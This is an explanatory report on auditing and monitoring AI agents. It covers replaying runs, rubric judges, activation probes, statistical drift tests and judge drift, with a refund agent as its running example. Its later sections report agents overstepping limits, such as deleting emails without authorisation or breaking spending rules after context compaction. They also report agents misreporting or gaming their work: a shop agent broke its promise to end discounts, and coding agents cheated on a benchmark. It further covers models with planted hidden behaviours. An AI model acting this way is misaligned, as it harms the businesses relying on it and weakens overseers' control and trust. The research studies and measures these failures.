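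*Chronicle* (2026) lists reasons why rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the original run. Model outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. *Chronicle* therefore reruns only the components under test and takes everything else from the record. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the refund agent looks up the customer's payment history when rerun without the note, but didn't in the original run, the record contains no result for that lookup, and the retailer needs a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the original run.

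Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that even unchanged runs are hard to restore. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, and reran the agent's recorded code without calling the language model. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the original. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of this gap came from printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When they compared only final database contents and test results, the gap shrank to four runs.

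Small differences of this kind can still matter if the agent continues. In one case, two reconstructions had the same outputs and database contents, but one had reused a single login token while the other had created new ones. After logging out, a program could still use the old token to add a playlist in one reconstruction but not in the other. An auditor who replayed a refund case with a similar mismatch might blame the account note for a difference that came from the login.

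The retailer also needs access to the model that made the decision. If the provider withdraws the January model, nobody can replay a January refusal, and rerunning the case on a newer model tests a different agent. If the provider encrypts the model's reasoning, staff can change what the agent reads but can't edit the reasoning.

### Judging traces by rubric

A company that can't replay a run can ask another language model to judge the run's trace against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In a February 2026 study from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Chaduvula and colleagues argue that this suits agents better than attribution does. Alongside the 50 airline tasks, they used 33 web research tasks from the AssistantBench benchmark. An agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted the web tasks. GPT-5 then judged whether each run had violated any of six criteria: acting in line with the goal, following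 a coherent plan, calling tools correctly, choosing suitable tools, keeping track of the state of the case, and recovering from errors.

According to the abstract, losing track of the state reduced the probability of success in the airline tasks by 49%. This relative fall equals 36 percentage points.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the study's results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. With 19 failures and 31 successes, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the fault were unrelated to failure. But the study compared six criteria and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, multiplying the unrounded p-value by six, gives about 0.16. Incorrect tool calls were more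 common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). The web tasks add little evidence because the agent completed only two of the 33, or 6%, although the study reports its accuracy on them as 17.39%.

To compare rubrics with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from GPT-5's six verdicts and calculated SHAP scores for it. Acting in line with the goal had the most influence, followed by state tracking and correct tool calls. They conclude that attribution can summarise many runs but can't locate the failure in a particular one. That is true of these scores, but it was almost inevitable because the six verdicts left out the individual steps. Applying attribution to what the agent read at each step, as Qian and colleagues did, would have been a fairer test.

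Rubric judging doesn't establish causes either, since the judge only reads the trace. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational. To find out whether losing track of the state made the airline agent fail, someone would have to correct the state at that step and let the agent continue.

Their most useful proposal for a company is the Minimal Explanation Packet, which keeps an explanation with its evidence and the results of checks on it. For the grinder refusal, the packet could contain the following.

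| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent refused because of a note about two earlier refunds. |
| Evidence and context | The customer's message, order record, returns policy, account notes, tool calls and results |
| Verification | The agent refused in 97 of 100 unchanged reruns and in 4 of 100 without the note. |

The packet can hold a log, a stated reason and a replay result together, and an auditor could tell from an empty last row that nobody had checked the explanation. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their own analysis but did not test whether it helps auditors.

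### Explanations from inside the model

Other researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula trained to detect something in those numbers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses one to estimate the probability that an agent's trajectory is unsafe:

s(τ) = σ(u · x(τ) + c)

x(τ) contains the activations from one layer of the model, u and c are weights learned from labelled runs, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probes detected risk more reliably than the outputs of guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on middle layers detected errors in tool calls, including types of error that were absent from their training data.

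A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned an incidental pattern. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a study in which near-perfect probe scores could reflect such patterns rather than malicious content.

Changing a model's activations is a stronger test. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the choice between calling a tool and answering directly to a single direction in the activations. Adding this direction restored tool calls for prompts that had not produced one, and subtracting it suppressed calls the model would otherwise have made.

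In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) used interventions to rule out the explanation that models choose the wrong tool because they overlook the right one in a long list. In 80% of the failures Chen examined, the model's attention, a measure of how strongly it weights each part of its input, was highest on the correct tool. Reordering or repeating the tool's description fixed at most 23% of failures, while interventions on the later stage where the model selects a tool fixed 59% to 91%. An auditor who treated attention as an explanation would therefore have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

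Activations can also reveal a change in a model's general character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of three open-weight models playing 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, with those from their ordinary assistant behaviour. The difference provided a scale for measuring how far a model had moved from its usual persona. Models stayed close to that persona during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Their position on the scale correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often they answered a harmful request on the next turn.

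Limited, practical requests kept the models near their usual persona, and a refund desk deals mostly with requests of this kind. A distressed customer might have a different effect. However, the scale measures only how much a model resembles its default assistant, so an agent could keep its usual persona while misapplying the returns policy.

Most businesses can't use these methods, because they rent a model from a provider and have no access to its weights or activations. For this reason, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) rejects them for its own design. A provider could run the probes and report the results, but its customers would have to trust the report.

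Auditors without access to a model's internals may be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the auditing AI agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and collected the answers.

### Whether these explanations help reviewers

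Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Shapley explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The participants saw each model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. None of the eight made their decisions reliably more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% or more.

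Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar problem with text. People who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct, if they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

Neither study gave people replay results, and both asked them to judge individual answers or cases. An auditor who wants to know whether account notes affect refusals has a different task, which comparing flip rates addresses directly. The retailer therefore has good reason to give its auditors replay results, but much less reason to expect a chart of Shapley values to help an employee decide whether to approve a 260-euro refund.

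## The view that behaviour should be monitored without explanations

Advocates of statistical monitoring think companies should put most of their effort into counting what their agents do. They argue that harm comes from an agent's actions, and that a refund paid to the wrong person costs the retailer the same whatever the model was computing at the time. One database query is enough to count the refunds an agent approved last week, whereas testing ten possible causes of a single refusal can take 1,100 reruns. Counting also works when the provider hides the model's reasoning, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent's stated reasons are true.

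Manufacturers have worked this way for a century. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented control charts, which plot a measurement of a process over time between an upper and a lower limit. A point outside the limits is a sign that something has changed and that staff should look for the cause. Staff can use a chart to notice that a machine's bolts are getting longer even if they don't know how the machine works.

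### What a company can count

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, AWS guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud, states that monitoring speed and error rates is not enough, because subtle drift appears first in behaviour. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data, including how many reasoning steps the agent takes, which tools it selects and how often it escalates. A refund desk could use the following measures.

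| Measure | Available | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, escalation rate, and override rate (share of the agent's decisions that staff reverse) | Same day | z-test, CUSUM |
| Tool frequencies and order, such as how often the agent checks the policy before paying | Same day | Chi-squared, PSI |
| Amounts paid | Same day | Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions |
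| Wording of messages | Same day | Two-sample test on embeddings |
| Complaints, payment disputes and refunds that turn out to be fraudulent | Weeks or months later | z-test on all decisions made in the same week |

The late outcomes matter most, but the retailer can't wait for them. Banks have the same difficulty with credit scores. If a bank lends to 100 customers with an average 5% risk of default over 12 months, it has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks check in the meantime whether their customers still resemble the ones they built the model on. Such early measures can mislead, since they may stay stable while inflation is already making it harder for customers to pay.

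Some researchers combine several measures of behaviour into one score, such as the Agent Stability Index. A single score is easier to read, but separate measures give staff a better idea of what to investigate.

### A rise in approvals

Suppose the refund agent approved 60% of requests in the baseline period and 63% of 2,000 requests this week. The z-test divides this change by the variation expected from chance:

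z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = (0.63 − 0.60) / √(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000) ≈ 2.7

Here p̂ is this week's rate, p₀ is the baseline rate and n is the number of requests. If nothing has changed, z lies outside ±1.96 in about 5% of weeks and outside ±2.7 in less than 1%. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula treats the baseline rate as exactly known. If the retailer had only one earlier week of 2,000 requests to compare with, that week's rate would be uncertain too, and z would drop to 1.95, just inside the usual limits. With four weeks of baseline data, z would be about 2.5.

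A large z doesn't mean that the change matters, because large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. A company with 200,000 requests a week would get the same z of 2.7 from a rise to 60.3%. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the size of the change in a way that doesn't grow with the sample.

### A change in the agent's choice of tools

Suppose every run ends with one of three tool calls: refund the customer, send a refusal or escalate to staff. In the baseline period, the shares were 50%, 30% and 20%. Now they are 55%, 35% and 10%. If staff approve half of the cases they receive, the overall refund rate is 60% in both periods (50 + 10 before, 55 + 5 now). Monitoring only that rate would miss that the agent now decides half the cases it used to escalate.

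Many credit analysts would test these shares with the population stability index (PSI), where qᵢ is the baseline share of group i and pᵢ its current share:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≈ 0.005 + 0.008 + 0.069 ≈ 0.08

By custom, analysts treat a PSI under 0.1 as no meaningful change, so they would pass this agent. The chi-squared test gives the opposite answer:

χ² = n × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ = 2,000 × (0.005 + 0.008 + 0.050) ≈ 127

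With three groups, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. The retailer would have reached that after about 100 requests, which is less than a day's work for the agent.

The tests disagree because χ² grows with the number of cases, while the usual PSI limit is the same for any sample size. With three groups and 2,000 cases, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.001, so 0.08 is about 80 times what we would expect without drift. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better way to set the limit, which is to draw many simulated samples from the baseline shares and see how large the PSI gets. Here that limit would be about 0.003.

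The chi-squared test assumes that cases are independent. This is roughly true if the retailer counts only the final tool call for each request. If it counted every call, several would come from the same run, and the test would exaggerate the evidence for drift.

### False alarms

A retailer that tests 20 metrics a week at the 5% level should expect an average of one false alarm a week when there is no drift (20 × 0.05). If the metrics are independent, 64% of weeks without drift will have at least one false alarm. Staff who investigate a few of these and find nothing will soon stop investigating alarms.

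The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each metric must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires a z-score beyond about 3.02. This reduces false alarms to roughly one every 20 weeks, but the rise in approvals from 60% to 63% no longer triggers an alarm.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset in which nothing changed. PSI, with ten groups and a limit of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. Frequent alarms are expected at 50 cases, because chance alone then produces an average PSI of about 0.18. The KS test raised an alarm on less than one day in 30 at every sample size. A company whose agent makes 50 decisions a day should therefore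 not run PSI on daily data.

Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without it at every sample size. The correction is sound in theory, though this experiment doesn't show that it reduces false alarms.

Checking one metric more often causes the same problem as checking more metrics. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a common practice of rerunning a z-test on recent data whenever a new result arrives. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, this produced a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the simulated streams. Li replaces it with a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

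Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(q₀ − gₙ)), with W₀ = 1

gₙ is the latest measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, q₀ is its baseline average, and λₙ is the size of the bet, chosen before gₙ is known. This version bets on a fall. If nothing has changed, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the probability that W ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. Li's version, set to allow false alarms in at most 10% of streams, produced them in 3%.

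### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

Suppose approvals rise by half a percentage point a week, starting from 60%. The retailer compares each week with the previous four, a method known as a rolling baseline. Those four weeks are 2.5 weeks old on average, so the gap is always about 1.25 points:

z = 0.0125 / √(0.24 × (1/2,000 + 1/8,000)) ≈ 1.0

After 21 weeks the approval rate has passed 70% and the agent is paying about 210 more refunds a week than in the baseline period, but z is still about 1. Random variation would push z past the 1.96 limit in roughly one week in six, but these scattered alarms would look like the false ones staff already receive. The stricter limit of 3.02 would produce an alarm in only about one week in 44.

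If the baseline is instead fixed at the four weeks before the rise began, the gap keeps growing. On average, z passes 1.96 in the fifth week, when the rate is 62.5%, and 3.02 in the eighth, when it is 64%.

AWS nevertheless recommends rolling baselines and lists setting a baseline once at deployment among its "anti-patterns". It argues that normal behaviour changes for legitimate reasons, so a fixed baseline will eventually cause every day to be flagged as anomalous. After the retailer extends its return window from 30 days to 60, for instance, the old approval rate is useless for comparison. But in the same guidance AWS promises early warning of "a slowly rising escalation rate", and a rolling baseline would rise with that rate and hide the increase. The retailer can avoid both problems by keeping the baseline fixed until a named person approves a new one and records the reason. It can also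 run a rolling comparison to catch sudden jumps.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, makes better use of a fixed baseline. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published it in 1954. It adds up small deviations from week to week:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ > h

zₜ is the week's deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, and k is an allowance, often 0.5, that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. A second sum does the same for falls. With h = 5, the rising approval rate produces sums of 0, 0.4, 1.3, 2.6, 4.4 and 6.6, so the alarm comes in the sixth week.

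CUSUM's advantage is greater when a shift is small and permanent. If approvals moved to 61% and stayed there, CUSUM would take about 12 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations would take about 54 weeks, because it tests each week separately. Both would give a false alarm less than once in seven years. *GeomHerd* (2026) found the same pattern in a small simulation of slow drift, with median delays of 28 steps for CUSUM and 49 for a Shewhart rule at equal false-alarm rates. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a Shewhart chart missed a change in escalator maintenance data that CUSUM had clearly registered by the 16th observation.

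Someone still has to choose the threshold, h. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors medical risk models for unfairness, tested three thresholds across 48 runs and recommends none as a default. A lower threshold finds drift sooner but produces more false alarms. A company should first decide how many false alarms its staff can handle, then set the threshold using its own data from a period without drift.

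### Changes in wording

To compare messages statistically, a company can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares two batches of messages, such as the refusals from January (x) and October (y):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

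k measures how similar two messages are. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 between January refusals, 0.80 between October refusals, and 0.74 between a January and an October refusal. MMD² is then 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.48 = 0.12. To find out whether chance could explain this, staff shuffle the messages between the two batches 1,000 times and recalculate. If only four shuffles give a value of 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.004.

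The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. In Singh's experiment, which used numerical data, MMD with its default settings detected almost none of the shifts in people's ages, while the KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. An embedding that mainly captures the topic of a refusal could likewise miss a change from polite to curt.

### Fixed test cases

None of these tests can distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the cases it handles, such as the unwanted presents returned in January. The retailer can tell the two apart by running the same set of cases through the agent every week.

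A business could select 200 past requests whose decisions staff have approved, and store the messages, photographs and database contents for each. Each week, a copy of the agent would then handle all 200 requests using simulated tools. If 2% of decisions normally differ from the approved ones because of run-to-run variation, staff should expect about four differences each week. Ten or more would occur by chance in less than 1% of weeks.

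The live and fixed results are most informative together. If live approvals rise but decisions on the fixed cases stay the same, customers are probably sending different requests. If both change, the cause is more likely to be the agent or something it depends on.

However, fixed test cases may not cover all of the agent's current work. A set from last year contains no concert tickets if the retailer only recently started selling them. Tests that start with an empty memory will also miss drift caused by what the agent has accumulated in live use, so the test copy needs the agent's current memory.

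Running 200 cases adds 10% to the agent's weekly workload. DailyBench, a public attempt at scheduled testing, ran a standard set of questions on five language models four times a day. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost 5 dollars a day. That is a lot for a volunteer project but very little for a company whose agent pays out thousands of euros.

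### Silent changes to a hosted model

A provider can change the model behind its service without telling customers, for example by substituting a compressed version that is cheaper to run. Changes can also be accidental, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

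Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether a service's responses differed from those of a reference model. They sent the service 25 prompts about ten times each and compared the two sets of responses using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), counting two responses as similar if they had the same tokens in the same positions. The test can also compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones. It detected compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's version of one of four Meta Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave responses that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

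Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly monitoring would cost about 146 dollars a year per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues reduced this to 14 cents. Their method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares their averages. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, it found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers couldn't verify these findings because the four providers they asked either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the necessary probabilities.

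Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by searching for prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature setting, an ordinary prompt always produces the same first token, but a "border input" sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

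Three replies from an unchanged model would still match a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so the researchers used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

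Some tests are designed for providers that may try to hide which model they are serving. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one for open-weight models that is meant to withstand attempts to evade it. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Its test looks for a few responses that would be unusual for the advertised model, since legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the responses together. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues on unofficial resellers, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

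A change to the model may leave its refund decisions the same, and editing the prompt may alter those decisions even if the model hasn't changed. A sensible arrangement for the retailer is to run a test of the model that takes little compute every hour, and to run the 200 fixed cases whenever that test raises an alarm.

### When the AI judge drifts

An approval rate doesn't show whether the approvals were right, and staff can't check 2,000 decisions a week. Many companies therefore use a second language model, called an AI judge, to score the agent's work. If the average score falls, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

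Li separates changes in the agent from changes in the judge with 200 items that people scored once, before monitoring began. The current judge rescores one of them after every five new items. The items and their human scores stay fixed, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human ones. If an alarm on these items comes before an alarm on the agent's scores, or soon after it, the system attributes the change to the judge.

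When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the agent's scores too. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. But it needs enough human-scored items. When a simulated change made the judge much harsher, the method, using 50 such items and with one rescored after every 20 new items, wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 58 of 60 on the second.

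A changed judge may also almost stop distinguishing good work from bad, which is worse than becoming stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, which a company could largely correct by adjusting the scores. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 did more damage. The new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong. A company that monitored only the average score would have concluded that the judge had merely become more lenient.

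Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls to a new judge before it scores anything that matters. The company should use these calls to check how the scores have changed. If all the scores have simply shifted, recalibrating is enough. If the items now rank in a different order, the company has to score old items again. If the scores have bunched together, it should not use the new judge.

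*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge may stop agreeing with human standards because users, policies or types of case have changed. Li's 200 fixed items can't reveal this, so people have to keep scoring new cases. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 items a week. The operators compare the judge's agreement with the majority of raters to each individual rater's agreement with that majority, so they don't expect the judge to be more consistent than people. Reading the items also uncovers gaps in the scoring rules that the agreement figures don't show.

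### What an alarm leaves open

Critics of this view object that an alarm doesn't show why behaviour changed or whether the change is bad. The rise from 60% to 63% could mean that the agent now approves refunds for false claims about broken grinders. It could also mean that a new model has stopped misreading delivery dates and is approving refunds that customers should always have received. If the retailer automatically returned to the old version after every alarm, it would sometimes bring back a fault that the new version had fixed.

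Defenders accept this and answer that an alarm helps staff decide where to look. Du Pisanie and colleagues expect a bank to investigate the reason for a shift once a test has found one, and the tests of hosted models are also meant to prompt closer examination. At the refund desk, staff could break the extra 60 approvals down by product, type of request, and model and prompt version. If nearly all of them concern damaged goods and began on the day of a prompt change, staff can replay a few dozen of those cases with the old prompt. Monitoring covers every decision with little effort, and staff run the more demanding tests only on the cases that need them. Some researchers would go further and monitor attribution scores in the same way as approval rates.

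This answer works well for changes that affect many cases, but less well for changes confined to a small group. Suppose approvals fall from 60% to 30% among customers who together send 20 requests a week. The overall rate drops by only 0.3 points, too little to notice, although z within the group is −2.7. Li found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did, at the same cost. But the retailer has to choose the right groups in advance, and each added group brings more false alarms.

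Comparison with a baseline also can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If the agent has always counted earlier refunds against customers, the baseline includes the wrongful refusals, and each later week will match it. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, similarly note that monitors built on reference data may miss kinds of drift the data don't cover. They propose a measure that needs no reference data, based on how much each message helps predict the next one, but they haven't yet tested whether it detects drift.

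Nor do these statistics help the customer whose refund the agent refused, because a weekly approval rate can't tell her why.

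## How much agents drift and why

No published study appears to measure how many business agents drift in a year, so a company can't use the rate for agents like its own to decide how much monitoring to pay for. Measuring this would require following a large sample of agents for months. The existing evidence consists of a little data from real use, several experiments that put real models in controlled situations, one simulation that projects very large effects, and a few figures published by providers. The experiments provide the most evidence about causes, but because researchers designed the situations to produce drift, the results don't show how often such situations arise in ordinary work, such as handling refunds.

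### Agents that run shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. It lost money. Customers talked it into offering discount codes. When one customer questioned this, the agent announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. A second phase with newer models and better tools was more successful commercially, although employees could still talk the agent into bad deals.

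This is weak evidence of drift, because there was only one agent and no approved baseline, and the agent may have been giving in to customers from the first day. But the return of the discount codes does show that an agent's promise to change its behaviour is not evidence that it has changed.

Andon Labs also simulates this kind of business in Vending-Bench, a test that uses real models. In the original 2025 version, even the best models had runs in which they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't fully explain them. The later Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and ranks models by their final bank balance, which is a poor measure of drift because an agent can make money while ignoring its instructions.

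### Rules lost when the history is shortened

Compaction, in which the harness shortens a long history, usually produces a summary. If the summary omits a rule and the harness doesn't supply the rule again, the agent no longer has it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this loss in real use. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given a coding agent before a compaction, drawn from 44 sessions. A language model judged whether the next summary preserved each instruction. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions, or 75.5% according to a second judge. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

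An agent can often recover the first kind of instruction from its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, an invoice agent could look up which invoices it has paid, but it could not look up a manager's instruction from three hours ago to hold payments to one supplier. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the coding agents later broke the rules they had lost.

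Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. A user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history and the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction but did so in 30 sessions afterwards.

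The summary preserved the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in two of the 25 that kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five continuation messages, so they are less informative than 100 independent trials. Losing the instruction does not explain every deletion, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may be part of the reason.

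In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) used rules closer to those of a business. Agents built on seven models received a rule, did some harmless work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history available, they never broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. One rule, similar to the refund agent's 200-euro limit, banned purchases above 100 dollars, and the agents broke it in 43% of runs.

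Violations of company rules of this kind rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by six. This is probably because models learn the safety norms in training and don't depend on the conversation for them. A company that tests only general safety could therefore miss a rise in violations of its own rules.

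Most of these violations seem to happen because the summary omits the rule, not because it shortens the history. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from a summary and in none when he put it back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found no violations after compactions that kept the rules. The model that writes the summary also matters. In a small test, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in one of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries and in eight of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's.

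Chen's 30% is probably high for a single compaction, because he made the summaries very short. When he varied their length, agents broke the rules in 7% of runs with a limit of 300 words and 28% with a limit of 15. But a long task can involve many compactions, and each new summary builds on the last. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

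The agents in that experiment had started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they began. Compacting more often made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had the largest context windows of the models that compacted regularly. A company that monitored only whether its agent finished its work would not notice that it had lost the rules.

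Vendors' figures, too, tend to measure performance. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that clearing old tool results improved an agent's score on an internal search evaluation by 29%. Their own test of a similar method found no clear improvement on any of three benchmarks. Neither result shows whether the agents still followed their instructions. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one data-analysis benchmark by 6.4 points but pushed some weaker agents into long, repetitive runs.

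Compaction poses little risk to the refund agent if it starts a new session for each customer, because a case with five tool calls won't fill the context window. The risk is greater for an invoice agent that works through a month's backlog in one session. The risk also depends on where the company puts the rule. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness preserved. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it was in the agent's memory.

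### Goal drift in a trading agent

An agent can also stop following a goal that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated fund manager that bought and sold stocks each quarter. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. News articles and emails from stakeholders then argued for the other goal, without ever instructing the agent to change. The researchers calculated two scores:

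drift by action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

drift by inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks that suit the competing goal. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift by action is 0.2. If unsuitable stocks make up 5% of its final portfolio in the baseline and 45% in the test, its drift by inaction is 0.4. Both scores count movement in the opposite direction as zero.

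The first experiment measured only drift by action. Under a plain prompt, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal". The high scores under the plain prompt may partly reflect reasonable behaviour, since a fund manager should arguably take it into account when stakeholders write that they care about emissions.

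The second experiment is harder to explain in this way. The agent's long-term goal was to cut emissions, but it was instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch back to that goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

| Model | Drift by action under pressure (profit goal, plain prompt) | Behaviour after the temporary profit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift by action in 240 runs; slight drift by inaction in the hardest conditions |
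| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift, increasing with the length of the profit phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, almost no drift by action, but increasing drift by inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters, even without pressure |

Drift by inaction was consistently larger than drift by action. Agents often bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they already had. Someone monitoring only a trading agent's purchases would therefore have missed much of the drift.

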